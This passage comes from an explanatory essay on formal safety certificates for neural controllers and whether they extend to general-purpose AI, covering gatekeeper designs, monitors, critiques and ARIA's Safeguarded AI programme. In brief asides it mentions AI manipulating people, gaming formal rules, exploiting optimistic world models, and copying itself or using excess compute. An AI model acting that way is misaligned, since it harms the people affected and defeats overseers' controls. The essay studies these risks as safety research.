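Moving from the pendulum to the cart-pole, a pendulum on a moving cart, reverses the pattern of 2019. Training took at least 20 minutes for the pendulum and about two hours for the cart-pole. Checking time rose from a few seconds to most of a day, so checking is now the slower step. These controllers are neural networks, while those of 2019 were linear.

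Much of the difficulty comes from $\dot V$, which multiplies the slope of $V$ by the rate at which the state changes. Linear functions bound products poorly, and each additional variable adds another product. Some groups avoid the derivative by modelling time as a series of short steps and comparing $V$ from one step to the next, but their proofs do not cover what happens between steps.

For the six-variable quadrotor, the tool checked only a thin band of states at the edge of the set, where $V$ lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. Since $V$ falls throughout the band, no trajectory can cross it outward. This is a useful safety property, but it does not show that the drone reaches its target. Li's team also trained a controller for the full twelve-variable quadrotor. More than a million simulated trajectories converged, yet a gradient-guided search still found states that violate the Lyapunov condition.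 Because of these violations, this $V$ cannot be used to prove that the controller works, though they do not prove that it fails.

### Certifying the parts separately

If a large system consists of small parts, an engineer can try to certify each part and then combine the results. Six parts with two state variables each would need a grid of $10^{24}$ points if checked together. If each part is checked separately, with one input from a neighbour as an extra variable, the six grids need six million points in total.

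The parts influence one another, so each certificate has to allow for outside inputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work with Lyapunov functions that satisfy a condition of the form

$$\dot V(x)\le \alpha(a)-\kappa(V(x)),$$

where $a$ is the input and both $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are zero at zero and positive elsewhere. Without any input $V$ falls, and a small input can push it up only to a limited level. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The combined system is certified if the guarantees of the parts, together with any assumption about inputs from outside, imply the assumptions that the parts rely on.

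Stable parts can form an unstable system, as two coupled variables show. Let $dx/dt=-x+ky$ and $dy/dt=-y+kx$, where $k$ is the strength of the coupling. Each variable returns to zero if the other is held there. For $V=x^2+y^2$, the rate satisfies $\dot V\le-2(1-k)V$ for any positive $k$, which proves stability if $k$ is below 1. Raising $k$ to 2 changes only how strongly each variable responds to the other, but if the two start out equal and positive, both grow without limit. The parts must therefore settle faster than their neighbours disturb them, or have "enough slack", as Capucci and Myers put it.

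Their paper, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supplies the algebra for such combinations and leaves practical tools to future work. When the parts resemble one another, there is a more direct way to reduce the work. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which neural certificates learned for a small network of parts carry over to a larger one, even if signals between the parts arrive late. For example, one certificate might serve many vehicles in a row of identical ones.

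Neither approach helps much with a machine that doesn't divide naturally into parts. In the two-link robot, the acceleration of each link depends strongly on the motion of the other, so certificates for the separate links may not have enough slack to combine. A single large neural network is even harder to divide, because training does not give its layers separate tasks or limit what passes between them.

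### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. One result shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

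Software suits this kind of work because a proof can follow the structure of the code. For example, a proof that a loop never reads past the end of a list can rely on a property that every pass through the loop preserves. One argument then covers any number of passes. Finding such properties and writing out the steps used to be most of the work. A language model can now do both, and its mistakes do little harm because a proof checker rejects them.

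The weights of a trained network have no comparable structure. dReal's proof for a neural Lyapunov function is a long list of boxes with a reason for discarding each, and a language model can't shorten that list by writing quickly. It might make the search easier by proposing a certificate with a simpler formula or finding a good way to divide the system. An AI system could also derive tighter bounds for the slope of the tanh function, which Li's team did by hand.

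If software proofs become easy to produce, they could also make existing results more trustworthy. A proof that the code of dReal or alpha-beta-CROWN is correct would remove the risk of a bug in the verifier, but it would not make the search faster.

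## From controllers to general-purpose AI

If a certificate can prove that a learned controller keeps a pendulum upright, perhaps a similar certificate could prove that a general-purpose AI system does no harm. Neither Gao nor Dalrymple and colleagues put the argument so simply, but it is the natural way to read Gao's results as support for guaranteed safe AI. It needs four premises:

- People can write down the relevant state of the world and how it changes.
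- They can define unacceptable outcomes in terms of that state.
- The model includes every effect that matters.
- A computer can finish the check.

All four are plausible for a pendulum. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much harder case, a household robot that cleans rooms, fetches things and moves around the residents while "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Its controller consists of vision-language models, which are large networks that process images and text, and it keeps learning while in use.

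"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" has one scale for world models and another for specifications, each ranking approaches by how much safety they would give if they worked. The scales show how far apart controllers and general-purpose AI are.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The verdicts of human judges |
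| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts |
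| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in every context |

The pendulum is at level 3 on both scales. The robot's specification is still written in ordinary language, so it would reach level 2 at best, with another AI system deciding what counts as harm.

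### People in the model

A pendulum's state can be described with two numbers, whereas the world model sketched for the robot includes home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot's behaviour. The sketch leaves out the residents, even though the specification forbids harming them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede elsewhere that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

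They propose to model people nondeterministically instead. Such a model gives a set of things a person might do, rather than predicting what the person will do, and the verifier must show that the robot is safe for all of them. The unknown disturbance in the earlier one-variable example works the same way.

A simple barrier function shows what this could achieve in a home. Suppose the robot moves at speed $v$ at a distance $s$ from a person, brakes at a rate $a$, and nobody approaches it faster than $w$. It needs $v/a$ seconds to stop. In that time it covers $v^2/2a$ and the person covers at most $wv/a$, so the robot can stop before they touch if

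$$h(s,v)=\frac{v^2}{2a}+\frac{wv}{a}-s\le 0 .$$

Full braking keeps $h$ from rising, whatever the person does, so a robot that brakes fully as soon as $h$ reaches zero will have stopped by the time of any contact.

Covering a larger set of human behaviours makes the proof more trustworthy, but it also forces the robot to move more slowly. With $a=2$ m/s² and $w=2$ m/s, a robot half a metre from someone may move at up to 0.45 m/s. If the model must also cover a child running at 4 m/s, the limit falls to 0.24 m/s.

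Requiring a proof of safety is probably too restrictive for a system that gives advice. A reader might do almost anything after reading a paragraph, and hardly any useful paragraph is safe for every possible reaction.

### Defining harm

The barrier function rules out only one kind of harm, a collision with a moving robot. It does not cover spilling tea or giving someone the wrong medicine. Engineers could add a formal rule for each harm they think of, but a system that optimises strongly can satisfy the rules while defeating their purpose. For example, a robot that must keep contact forces low might comply by never helping anyone who has fallen.

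*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at ARIA, gives a more general form of specification. It limits the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. This deals with causation, but someone still has to define "injured" in terms of the model's state. The comparison with doing nothing also allows harmful omissions. A robot that fails to give a patient insulin would meet the specification, because the patient would also have gone without it if the robot had done nothing.

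Dalrymple and colleagues reply that safety is often easier to specify for a whole system than for its components. Nobody can formally define what it means for a vision network to recognise pedestrians correctly in every image, but "the car hits no one" is easy to state. Gao's proofs already specify safety at the system level, since the Lyapunov conditions constrain the pendulum's motion rather than individual weights.

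The same difficulty then arises in the world model. The household robot gets the distance $s$ from its cameras, so the proof needs a limit on the error in that measurement. If the vision network fails to detect a person lying on the floor, the error may be several metres.

### Effects outside the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that, even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather advocates of formal verification spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but thinks its advocates claim too much for it.

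Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write models, but it doesn't make any particular model accurate. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a network might predict people well enough to manipulate them with only a black-box model (level 1). An audited guarantee needs a level 3 model, and nobody may be able to turn the network's predictions into one that experts can audit.

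Their third reply is to carry the model's uncertainty into the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for $n$ steps if the model is right. Then

$$P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps})\ge(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

If the model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, the proof guarantees safety over 1,000 steps with a probability of at least $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The true probability may be much higher, since many model errors do no harm.

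A robot that takes one step per second reaches 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes. To guarantee 99% safety over a year, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence by testing would take one robot about 300 years of operation without a model error, or 300 robots one year. The test homes would also have to resemble the homes where the robots later work.

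Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next. This shortens each proof, but ten periods of 100 steps, each with a bound of about 90%, still give a combined bound of about 37%. The pauses help only if people use them to find and correct errors in the model. A monitor that compares observations with the model can help before the next pause. If it detects someone approaching at 3 m/s when the model assumes a maximum of 2 m/s, a backup controller can stop the robot.

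The formula also requires $\varepsilon$ to hold for the steps the system actually takes. A system that searches for high-scoring plans will tend to find situations where the model is too optimistic, because plans look best there. Errors could then be far more common than in testing.

A single false assumption about an AI system's surroundings can void a guarantee. If a proof assumes that a test computer has no internet connection, but someone has connected it by mistake, the proof does not cover anything the system does to computers outside the test.

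### The size of the check

Gao's methods already have trouble with some systems of six state variables. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a very small language model has a few billion parameters. That is roughly a hundred million times as many as the pendulum's Lyapunov function has. A proof about the household robot's weights also stops applying as soon as the robot learns something new.

Hatfield-Dodds also warns that proofs about real numbers are irrelevant to networks that compute with rounded floating-point numbers. dReal does treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the objection is too strong for Gao's tiny networks, because an engineer could include the small rounding error in the formula as a disturbance. In a large network, rounding errors can build up over many layers and are much harder to bound.

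There is also a theoretical argument for pessimism. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification", roughly a system's check on the meaning of its own output, are NP-complete. This result alone does not show that such verification is impractical, since the problems dReal solves can also be NP-complete, and it solves small ones quickly.

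### Replacing the network with verified code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) accept that the inner workings of language models are "far too messy" for easy verification. They propose using neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having AI rewrite the results as ordinary software with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only this proof-carrying code.

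They expect little loss of performance, because they think the strength of neural networks lies in learning. Gradients show how to improve a network at every step of training, whereas searching through possible programs is very hard. Once training has found a good algorithm, a conventional program could run it just as efficiently.

A language model could write the program, or tools could analyse a trained network and extract its algorithm. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example of the second method. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned the network into Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

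Addition has a short, exact algorithm to extract, but recognising a person under a blanket may not. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using networks for them and would still have to deal with the risks. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI system may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late.

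They base their claim that this is the only path to controllable AI on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it, which a capable AI system may find. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the proof can be, so a system may be safe even though nobody will ever find the proof. One could in principle check a finite computer state by state, but 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

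The hardware needs proofs as well. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the "rowhammer" attack. A program rapidly rewrites the memory cells on either side of a protected cell, and the electromagnetic disturbance changes the protected cell's contents. A proof based on the circuit diagram would have wrongly shown this to be impossible. The site gives this as a reason not to expect proofs to settle how AI will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues instead conclude from attacks on hardware that proofs must extend down to the physics of the chips.

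Tegmark and Omohundro would also use such hardware to control dangerous machines. For example, a DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replies that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A specification that lists forbidden sequences would not require a model of the human body, but it would not stop a new pathogen.

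Omohundro has also described a narrower aim in online comments. He wants proofs that a specified class of attackers cannot do things such as extract cryptographic keys. He also wants secure hardware that limits how much computing power an AI system can use and whether it can copy itself.

Gao's methods could supply part of this plan. A Lyapunov or barrier function is a natural proof for control software to carry, and one version of dReal outputs a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. His methods do not extract programs from networks or model the physics of a chip.

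### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's ARIA thesis keeps the neural networks but gives each a narrow task. General-purpose AI models would have three jobs:

- They help experts write a mathematical model of one application, such as an electricity grid, together with its safety specification. Human teams audit both.
- They search for proofs that limit the probability of harm. A simple, formally verified program checks the proofs.
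- They provide the starting point for a smaller, task-specific network, trained so that it is easy to verify.

The safeguard built from these parts, called a "gatekeeper", lets the task-specific system act only within the agreed limits. If verification of the main controller fails, a backup controller with lower performance but stronger guarantees takes over. The check can also run during operation, when it needs to cover only the current situation. This avoids the exponential computation needed to check every case in advance.

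Gao's work fits this design better than it fits Tegmark and Omohundro's. The thesis lists barrier certificates among the acceptable proofs and suggests feeding counterexamples back into training, as Gao's loop does. The filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one is a small gatekeeper, though in a home it would also depend on correct measurements of the state.

Two gaps remain. A national grid has far more state variables than any system in Gao's experiments, so engineers would have to certify its parts separately. The gatekeeper also needs bounds on probabilities, but most of Gao's certificates give a yes-or-no answer for a system without randomness. The thesis lists a related certificate for random systems, the reach-avoid supermartingale, which is a function whose expected value falls as the system evolves.

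The proof checker cannot reject a mistake in the world model, so the human audit has to catch it.

### ARIA's change of plan

The ARIA programme had planned to test this approach on a much larger system than a pendulum. Its Technical Area 2 was to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller for "a complex system of significance" with verifiable bounds on the probability of harm. The controller also had to outperform controllers without certificates and cope better with adverse events. ARIA set aside £18 million for a single organisation and planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

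In November 2025, ARIA stopped the team selection shortly before applications closed. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team would have developed would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have chosen no team. ARIA's conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged".

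Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds a second reason in its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The original plan depended partly on international agreement. Dalrymple had argued that rival developers might agree to use advanced AI only with quantitative safety guarantees if this route took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value along the way. Ammann considers a timely consensus less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, and the £18 million has gone to tools for modelling and proof.

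ARIA did not say that certificates had failed. Ammann calls Lyapunov functions "the canonical example" of a certificate that is far easier to check than to find, and wants the new tools to store and reuse learned certificates. But checking can still be slow. The cart-pole controller of Li and colleagues took longer to check than to train.

The new programme starts with cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and evidence that proofs work. In an earlier American programme, verified software components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break each system.

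Software meets the four premises more easily than a household robot does. Programmers define the state and the rules for changing it, they can specify precisely that nobody gets in without valid credentials, and AI now writes many of the proofs. Attackers test the remaining premise, that the model omits nothing important.

Ammann lists power grids, medical devices and robots in human environments as possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in 2027. The planned comparison between certified and uncertified controllers on a complex system has lost its funding because Technical Area 2 was cancelled.
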